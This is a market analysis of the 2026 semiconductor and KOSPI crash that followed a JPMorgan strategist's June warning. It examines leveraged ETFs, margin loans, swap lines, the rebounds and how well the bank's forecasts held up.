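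Narrow breadth has been a poor guide to when the market will peak. On the New York Stock Exchange, the running total of rising shares minus falling ones peaked in April 1998, almost two years before the market did. Narrow breadth can also end either because the leaders fall or because other shares catch up. Both happened in July, when the equal-weighted S&P 500 reached a record while chip shares slumped. Investors who had swapped some chip shares for other companies would have done well. Selling the whole market because of narrow breadth would have meant missing the other companies' gains.

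### The forecast that divides the two sides

Cembalest and the optimists disagreed about how long the memory shortage would last and what chip makers would earn afterwards. They largely agreed about the state of the industry in June 2026. Both sides knew that memory was scarce, that P/Es were far below those of 2000 and that the hyperscalers were spending nearly all the cash they generated. Cembalest did not deny that AI companies' profits were growing quickly, and the optimists accepted that chip makers could not keep taking such a large share of the money from AI.

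Micron's share price gives a rough idea of how much depended on this. The stock traded at $904, or 6.8 times forward earnings, so analysts expected Micron to earn about $133 a share over the next year. If it earned that much for two years and then traded at its long-run average of 16.8 times earnings, later earnings of about $38 a share would justify the $904 price, ignoring interest and the cost of new factories. On the same assumptions, Morningstar's valuation of $455 requires only about $11. Neither figure assumes that the boom lasts beyond those two years, so the disagreement is over how much of its boom earnings Micron would keep.

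Applied Materials' record valuation was hard to reconcile with the optimists' case. Its shareholders were counting on a surge in orders for chip-making machines, but such a surge would eventually end the shortage that Micron's profits depended on. Shareholders in both companies could still make money if the factories using the new machines opened late enough.

In late November JPMorgan's technology analysts in Asia still expected no meaningful new capacity before early 2028, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Finds No Broad Peak Signal Across Semiconductor Cycle*. They estimated that cloud companies held only two to three weeks' stock of AI chips. Low stocks are encouraging because in past shortages customers hoarded chips and then abruptly stopped ordering. The analysts worried most about the pricing of long-term memory contracts. By then the SOX had fallen almost 40% from its peak, but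 that doesn't settle whether prices had been too high, since Morningstar's analysts did not expect the downturn in memory until 2029.

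## What happened to prices and borrowing after the warning

Both the SOX and the KOSPI set their record closes on 22 June, the day before Cembalest's report came out. By 4 December the SOX had lost 36% and the KOSPI 42.5%, though the KOSPI was still about a quarter higher than at New Year. These were its closing levels at the main turning points:

| Date in 2026 | KOSPI close | Change since the record close |
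|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 9,114.55 | – |
| 23 June | 8,203.84 | −10.0% |
| 25 June | 8,930.30 | −2.0% |
| 13 July | 6,806.93 | −25.3% |
| 29 July | 5,663.24 | −37.9% |
| 21 August | 6,912.95 | −24.2% |
| 15 October | 5,554.22 | −39.1% |
| 3 December | 5,518.27 | −39.5% |
| 4 December | 5,241.55 | −42.5% |

The last figure follows from The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks trim earlier gains late Monday morning* (2026), which puts the index at 5,290.88 on the morning of 7 December, up 49.33 points. Many news reports instead measure the fall from the KOSPI's highest level during trading, about 9,385 on 19 June. By that measure, the index was down 39.7% on 29 July.

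### Whether the report came before the first fall

Seoul's stock market closes at 3:30 p.m., which in June is 2:30 a.m. in New York, where JPMorgan has its headquarters. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026), time-stamped at the equivalent of 3:24 a.m. in New York on 23 June, already gives the day's closing prices. Unless JPMorgan released a report dated 23 June in the middle of the night, clients received it after the KOSPI had fallen 9.99%, so it can't have caused the crash.

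Both indices had already plunged in early June, when investors feared higher interest rates and an end to the chip makers' run of rising profits, according to Jun (2026) in *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*.

The order made little practical difference, because the KOSPI recovered almost at once. On 26 June it fell 519 points to 8,411.21 (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips*), so it must have closed at 8,930 the day before. A client who read the report the day it came out had two days to sell Korean shares within about 2% of the record close. The timing was even better for American chip shares, because the SOX had peaked the evening before the report.

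### The one-day fall of 23 June

Nobody found a convincing piece of news to explain the crash. Xinhua lists worries about the cost of AI infrastructure, SpaceX's plan to issue bonds, and losses in big technology shares in New York. *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (Jun, 2026) adds fears of higher US interest rates, but also quotes Han Ji-young, an analyst at the broker Kiwoom Securities, who doubted them. Han pointed out that oil, the dollar and ten-year US government bond yields had hardly moved, and thought investors were taking profits in chip shares after too much money had gone into them.

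Samsung and SK Hynix each fell about 12%, and because of their weight in the index, their losses accounted for much of the KOSPI's fall. Foreign investors sold a net 5.79 trillion won ($3.8 billion) of shares. The leveraged funds' automatic sales may have been larger, at almost $10 billion on the earlier estimate, although much of that would have been in futures and on markets abroad. At about 2:33 p.m., the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes because the KOSPI had been down more than 8% for a minute. After trading resumed, the index fell almost two percentage points further before the close. Leveraged funds and frightened investors both tend to sell at that time of day, so either could have contributed to the late fall.

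Retail investors bought a record net 11.11 trillion won of shares that day. They evidently expected the boom to continue after the crash, and it did for two days.

### The falls of July

Stocks fell sharply several times in July, amid different news each time. SK Hynix shares began trading in New York to strong demand on 10 July. Lee's *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off* (2026) reports that the following Monday they fell 15.37% in Seoul and the KOSPI fell 8.95%. A week later the index lost another 4.46%. Lee's *KOSPI falls toward 6,500 as chip sentiment remains weak* (2026) connects that fall with Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese AI company Moonshot. If cheaper models could compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, investors had reason to doubt that AI companies would keep buying so many chips. Fighting between the United States and Iran had also pushed oil above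 $90 a barrel.

The worst two days were 28 and 29 July. The reported trigger was CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, whose shares had soared on their Shanghai debut on 27 July. Its success suggested that Samsung and SK Hynix would face a better-funded competitor. But the KOSPI rose 0.97% on the day of the debut, according to Lee's *KOSPI ends slightly higher after intraday swings* (2026). The threat from China was real, but it had not grown much by the next day. The KOSPI nevertheless fell 10.84% that day, after a drop of only 2.23% in the SOX overnight, according to Lee's *'Black Tuesday'* (2026).

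On 29 July the trigger was domestic. SK Hynix reported record quarterly earnings, with profits up sixfold according to The Straits Times' *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026), but disappointed investors who had hoped for a definite plan to return money to shareholders. The company's shares fell 9.61%. The KOSPI opened higher and was up as much as 3.4%. It then plunged until it was down 12.63%, and recovered to close 5.98% lower, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 6 pct, trigger consecutive trading halts* (2026). News about memory chips seems unlikely to justify a swing of 16 percentage points within a day.

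Analysts quoted in *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off* (Lee, 2026) blamed the plunge on the market's dependence on two companies and the leveraged funds that track them. Retail investors bought a net 4.32 trillion won of shares on the Tuesday, then sold 2.93 trillion won on the Wednesday. The KOSPI had lost 31.8% since the end of June, more than in any month of the 1997 Asian financial crisis.

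Gupta and Roberts (2026) report in *Rotation, not reckoning* that the SOX fell nearly 24% from late June to 29 July. The two J.P. Morgan Private Bank strategists partly blame real interest rates (rates after expected inflation), which had risen by 0.27 percentage points in six weeks. Shares in the most indebted AI companies had fallen furthest. Higher rates hurt chip shares everywhere, though, so they don't explain why Korean shares did so much worse.

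### JPMorgan's account of July's deleveraging

JPMorgan's Korea strategists thought ordinary worries had started the decline and borrowed money had turned it into a crash. 李 summarises their first note, from around 21 July, which identifies four ways investors had borrowed or otherwise enlarged their bets: index futures and options, margin loans, leveraged ETFs, and swaps between banks and institutions. 卜 covers their second note, from 29 July, in *散户爆仓、外资流出，韩国会不会连环暴雷?* (2026). The table combines both notes.

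| Measure | Peak | About 21 July | About 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets in leveraged ETFs on Korean shares | $50bn | $26bn | $17bn |
| Hedge funds' longs for each $1 of shorts | $5.70 | under $4 | $3.20 (27 July) |
| Margin loans | over $25bn | about $21bn | about $20bn |
| The two memory makers' weights in the MSCI Emerging Markets index | 9.5% and 8.3% | 7.5% and 5.7% | 6.5% and 4.5% |

The strategists judged from these figures that leveraged ETFs had essentially finished shrinking by 29 July, and that hedge funds had made about 90% of their cuts. The falling weights in the last row eased the pressure on foreign funds that had been selling to stay within their limits on single holdings.

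The strategists considered leveraged ETFs and tighter swap lines more important than margin loans. A swap line is how much exposure a bank will give its clients through swaps. Trading in Korean shares had grown six- to sevenfold in a year and foreign funds had crowded into memory makers, so the banks were close to their limits. When a bank won't renew a swap, the fund loses its position and the bank sells the shares it held as a hedge. This is plausible, but 李 gives no total for the swaps, so we can't compare them with the other kinds of borrowing.

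The first note also said that the most violent selling had probably passed. A week later the KOSPI lost 16% in two days.

### How well the account holds up

The ranking of leveraged ETFs above margin loans looks right. If all the funds had a multiple of two, their exposure fell from $100 billion to $34 billion. With no money added or withdrawn by investors, the funds lost $33 billion on their holdings and sold another $33 billion. Any money investors added would have reduced those sales by the same amount. Even so, the sales were probably several times as large as the roughly $5 billion fall in margin loans.

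Taiwan's margin loans had grown 160% in a year, according to The Asia Business Daily, and its stock market also depends on chips. Yet its main index was down only about 3.8% during trading on 28 July, while Korea's fell by more than 10%, according to Associated Press' *South Korea’s Kospi index sinks more than 10% on heavy selling* (2026). Rapid growth in margin loans evidently wasn't enough to cause a crash on the Korean scale. The comparison is imperfect because Taiwan's largest company makes processors and faces less competition from CXMT.

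The leveraged ETFs that remained in late July were smaller because prices had fallen, but they were as leveraged as ever, so "finished" is a misleading word for what happened to them. A steady fall of 38% shrinks a fund with twofold leverage by about 61%, which would turn $50 billion into $19 billion even if no investor left. A rise in prices would make the funds grow again.

卜 calls the hedge fund figure a leverage ratio, but 李 describes the same measure as the ratio of longs to shorts, which does not directly measure borrowing. It falls when a fund sells shares, when it adds shorts, or when its longs lose more value than its shorts. If a decline of $2.50 was 90% of the adjustment, the strategists must have expected the ratio to settle at about $2.90.

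Independent figures from Goldman Sachs suggest that hedge funds had cut their holdings sharply but were not finished. On 22 July, Vincent Lin said that chip shares had fallen from 24% of clients' net exposure to 18%, still well above the 10% at New Year. Falling prices account for much of that drop. The SOX was then about 20% below its high, and a one-fifth fall in the value of chip holdings would cut their share from 24% to about 20% if other holdings stayed flat. Lin also reported the heaviest selling of technology shares in ten years of records. It began with the hyperscalers in early June, moved to chip makers later that month and reached makers of hardware components in July. Overall exposure was back to the middle of its three-year range, in what Lin called "a healthy reset".

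The strategists were less convincing about margin loans. Their dollar figures understate the decline, because the won rose by about 6% against the dollar between 23 June and 29 July. In won, the loans fell by a quarter, from about 38.5 trillion to 29 trillion. The KOSPI fell by 38% over roughly the same period, so the loans grew by about a fifth relative to the value of the shares. The strategists correctly reported that this ratio had declined over the year, but it had been rising since June.

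They also said that most of the reduction was in the KOSDAQ, the market for smaller companies. At the exchange rate of 20 July, $21 billion was about 31 trillion won, 7.5 trillion less than the June peak. Loans on KOSDAQ shares came to only 9.1 trillion won in mid-June, so they would have had to shrink by more than 40% in a month to account for even half of the drop.

The KOSDAQ fell 32% between 22 June and 29 July, although it contains neither Samsung nor SK Hynix. The strategists argued that July's losses were largely confined to a few very large companies, and the numbers of rising and falling shares on the KOSPI did hold fairly steady. But leveraged funds tied to the two memory makers can't have directly caused the KOSDAQ's fall. Margin loans may have mattered more there because they were large relative to the companies' size.

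### The August rebound

If forced selling pushes prices too low, they should recover once it stops. Korean shares did partly recover. On 5 August the KOSPI closed at 6,598, 17% above its low a week earlier (Lee, *KOSPI jumps nearly 4% as AI investment sentiment improves*, 2026). By 21 August it had reached 6,912.95 (Lee, *KOSPI closes higher as chip stocks offset US Treasury yield rise*, 2026). That was 22% above the low, and the index had regained about 36% of the points it lost after its record close.

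The rebound is hard to interpret because it came amid good news. The three largest cloud providers had just reported that their combined revenue was up 48% from a year earlier (Gupta and Roberts, 2026, *AI’s next act doesn’t have to choose*), which made it easier to believe they could keep paying for chips. On 19 August the US Treasury announced larger purchases of its own long-term bonds, which lowered interest rates for a while.

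That evening SK Hynix promised to buy back and cancel 40 trillion won of its own shares and to give shareholders at least half of its free cash flow, commitments it had failed to make in July. The next day its share price rose 12.73% and the KOSPI rose 5.89%, according to *KOSPI surges 5.9% as chipmakers rally on shareholder returns* (Lee, 2026).

Other buying had less to do with the news. Leveraged funds had to buy as prices rose, and many short sellers had to buy back the shares they had borrowed. In July the number of units in EWY, the largest fund of Korean shares listed abroad, had jumped by about 30%, mostly because people wanted to borrow them to bet on a fall. Short sellers who closed those bets in August helped push prices up, so the rebound was also partly exaggerated.

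On 1 September the KOSPI edged up to 6,835.80, even though foreign investors, institutions and private individuals were all net sellers. Park (2026) reports in *Corporate buybacks prop up KOSPI despite broad investor selling* that Korean companies bought a net 1.62 trillion won of shares that day, most of it probably through buybacks by Samsung and SK Hynix.

### October's fall and JPMorgan's comparison with July

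The KOSPI fell for seven sessions in a row between 6 and 15 October, losing about 20%. Competition from CXMT was again among the reported causes, for example in Morningstar's *South Korea's Kospi Slumps on Selloff in Chip Stocks* (2026), which covers the 13 October drop of more than 5%.

Higher interest rates caused more losses on the last day. US inflation for September was higher than expected, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5.3%. AI infrastructure companies had borrowed heavily to buy chips and power equipment, so they faced higher interest costs. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, fell 15.46% in New York, and Oracle fell 8.83%. The KOSPI then fell 7.57% on 15 October. *Black Thursday* (Lee, 2026) puts the lost market value at nearly 400 trillion won ($298 billion).

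This trigger deserves more weight than most of July's because higher borrowing costs reduce what chip makers' customers can afford. A rival's successful stock market debut, for example, provides little information about memory prices.

On 14 October, the day before the worst of the fall, a JPMorgan team led by Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou compared the market with that of July and found it weaker in four respects. Their findings appear in 赵's *摩根大通警告：本轮科技股暴跌与7月截然不同* (2026):

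- Retail investors had bought Korean shares heavily through ETFs in July. In October they were buying hardly any.
- There were few short positions to close. Borrowing of EWY units had barely changed, and bets against US memory makers and chip funds were low, so a rebound could not count on short sellers' purchases.
- Leveraged ETFs had grown back. Relative to the value of the shares they tracked, their assets were about 70% of the way from April's low to June's high.
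- The two memory makers had announced $40 billion of buybacks that were meant to last until November, but they had almost finished by mid-October.

赵 mistakenly places the earlier sell-off in July "last year". The same article describes leveraged funds recovering from that July's low in August and September, and dates the buybacks to August 2026.

The note's claim about July's retail buyers seems to conflict with the bank's account of 29 July, in which purchases of leveraged funds had stalled. Both can be right if people bought in the first weeks of July and then stopped. Leveraged ETFs could grow again despite Korea's restrictions on the Seoul funds because existing funds still grow when share prices rise. The JPMorgan measure probably also covers many funds outside Korea.

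Retail investors bought a net 1.29 trillion won of shares on 15 October, down from 4.32 trillion on 28 July and 11.11 trillion on 23 June. Foreign investors sold 3.6 trillion won, their eighth straight day of net selling. The Korea strategists had expected the selling to fade as the memory makers' weights in emerging-market indices came down. Those weights were well below their June level by October, so it is harder to argue that foreign investors were selling reluctantly.

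Panigirtzoglou's team explained in advance, with reasons anyone could check, why a rebound like the one after July's low was unlikely. Of all the bank's assessments, this has held up best. The KOSPI was up 22% three weeks after July's low, but seven weeks after 15 October it was 6% lower. The team also thought the longer-term outlook for technology companies remained good, but two months of prices is too short a record to judge that.

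### November and early December

The KOSPI kept fluctuating after October, with little net change. It fell sharply on 25 November on new doubts about how long the AI boom would last, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares slightly rebound amid AI uncertainties* (2026), and then rose for six sessions. The index was at about 5,221 on the third of those sessions, so it must have closed below that on 25 November, at least 43% below the record.

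Korea's exports doubled from a year earlier to a record of more than $121.6 billion in November, mainly because of chips. *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (Lee, 2026) also attributes the recovery partly to hope that the authorities would use a fund set up to support share prices. On 3 December the KOSPI closed above 5,500 for the first time in a month (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500*). Retail investors, who had bought during every fall in June, sold a net 2.4 trillion won of shares that day.

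The next day the index fell 5%. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026) attributes this to a news report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. The SOX fell 6.4% in New York a few hours later.

In late November JPMorgan's technology analysts in Asia were still positive about the industry, though they worried about long-term memory contracts. November's exports suggest that they were right about current demand. But investors were selling because they worried about how much OpenAI and other customers would be able to pay in later years, and the cloud companies' low chip inventories don't show that.

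By then the KOSPI was at 5,241.55, 34% below even the strategists' pessimistic case of 8,000. It would have had to rise by almost 140% in under seven months to reach their 12-month target of 12,500. Their July analysis implied that shares would recover once the forced selling ended. But four months after they said the leveraged funds' part in that selling was complete, the index was 7% below its July low.

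However, the gap between the two indices then narrowed, as the SOX fell by about another 16% from 29 July to 4 December, more than twice as much as the KOSPI. This is consistent with forced selling having pushed Korean shares too low in July and the general outlook for chips having then worsened. Large buybacks in Seoul could also have narrowed the gap.

### Cembalest's review of his own calls

On 1 September, in *Rear Window* (Cembalest, 2026), Cembalest sorted a year of his published views into hits and misses. "The bursting of the Korea/semiconductor/memory stock bubble" is one of nine hits. The six misses include "outsized gains in Korea, Taiwan and Japan".

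Both entries are fair, and they concern the same shares. On the day of the review, the KOSPI was 25% below its record close but more than 60% higher than at the start of the year. A client who had stayed out of Korea all year had avoided the crash but missed a much larger gain.

In his review, Cembalest credits the June report with a stronger claim than it made. The review is headed "look out below" and refers to a bubble that burst. In June he wrote of "signs of investor exuberance" but did not say that prices would fall, so nothing on page 10 would have been false if chip shares had gained another 50%. He also says in the review that Korean shares began to sell off "almost immediately after" publication, although they had already fallen 10% by then. A Korean investor who sold at the close on 23 June had avoided a further loss of 17% by the date of the review, and of 36% by 4 December.

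The review uses a chart of margin loans in Korea, Taiwan and China to illustrate how investors cut their borrowing. His colleagues in Seoul thought margin loans were the least important kind of borrowing. A chart of leveraged ETF assets would have supported the June warning better, since two of the warning's six charts were about those funds.

One success is weak evidence of skill, especially when the forecast has no date or size. Suppose someone who knows nothing about chips warns of a crash whenever an industry's shares have doubled in two years. By Greenwood and colleagues' definition, a fall of 40% within two years, those warnings would come true 53% of the time. Suppose a skilled forecaster is right 80% of the time. A client who thinks there is a 50% chance that Cembalest is skilled should then raise it to 60% after one correct warning:

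0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.53) = 0.60

The SOX had not yet met that definition, but Cembalest did not specify the size of the fall, so a 20% drop at some point in the following year would also have counted as a success. Shares as volatile as chip makers' often fall that much. If unskilled warnings meet this easier test 75% of the time and skilled ones 90%, the client should raise the probability that the warning was skilled only to 55%.

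The more useful part of the June page was its warning that borrowing would make a fall worse. July's events are much more direct evidence on this than the direction of prices is. Korean shares fell far more than the overnight news from New York seemed to warrant, leveraged funds sold tens of billions of dollars of exposure, and hedge funds cut their positions at a record pace. The page did not include swap lines, which JPMorgan's strategists ranked alongside leveraged ETFs.

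None of the six charts showed what might set off the falls. A day later, KB Securities published a note by Ilhyuk Kim that listed several risks. According to The Asia Business Daily, they included higher interest rates, a price war among AI developers and disappointment over share buybacks. News reports of the falls between July and October mentioned all three. But Kim also advised clients to buy more chip shares, which turned out to be poor advice.

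In his June podcast, though not on page 10, Cembalest worried about the AI business's dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic. That dependence caused December's fall. Six weeks before rising yields hit AI shares in October, *Rear Window* also warned that heavy borrowing by the big cloud companies might be helping to push up long-term interest rates.
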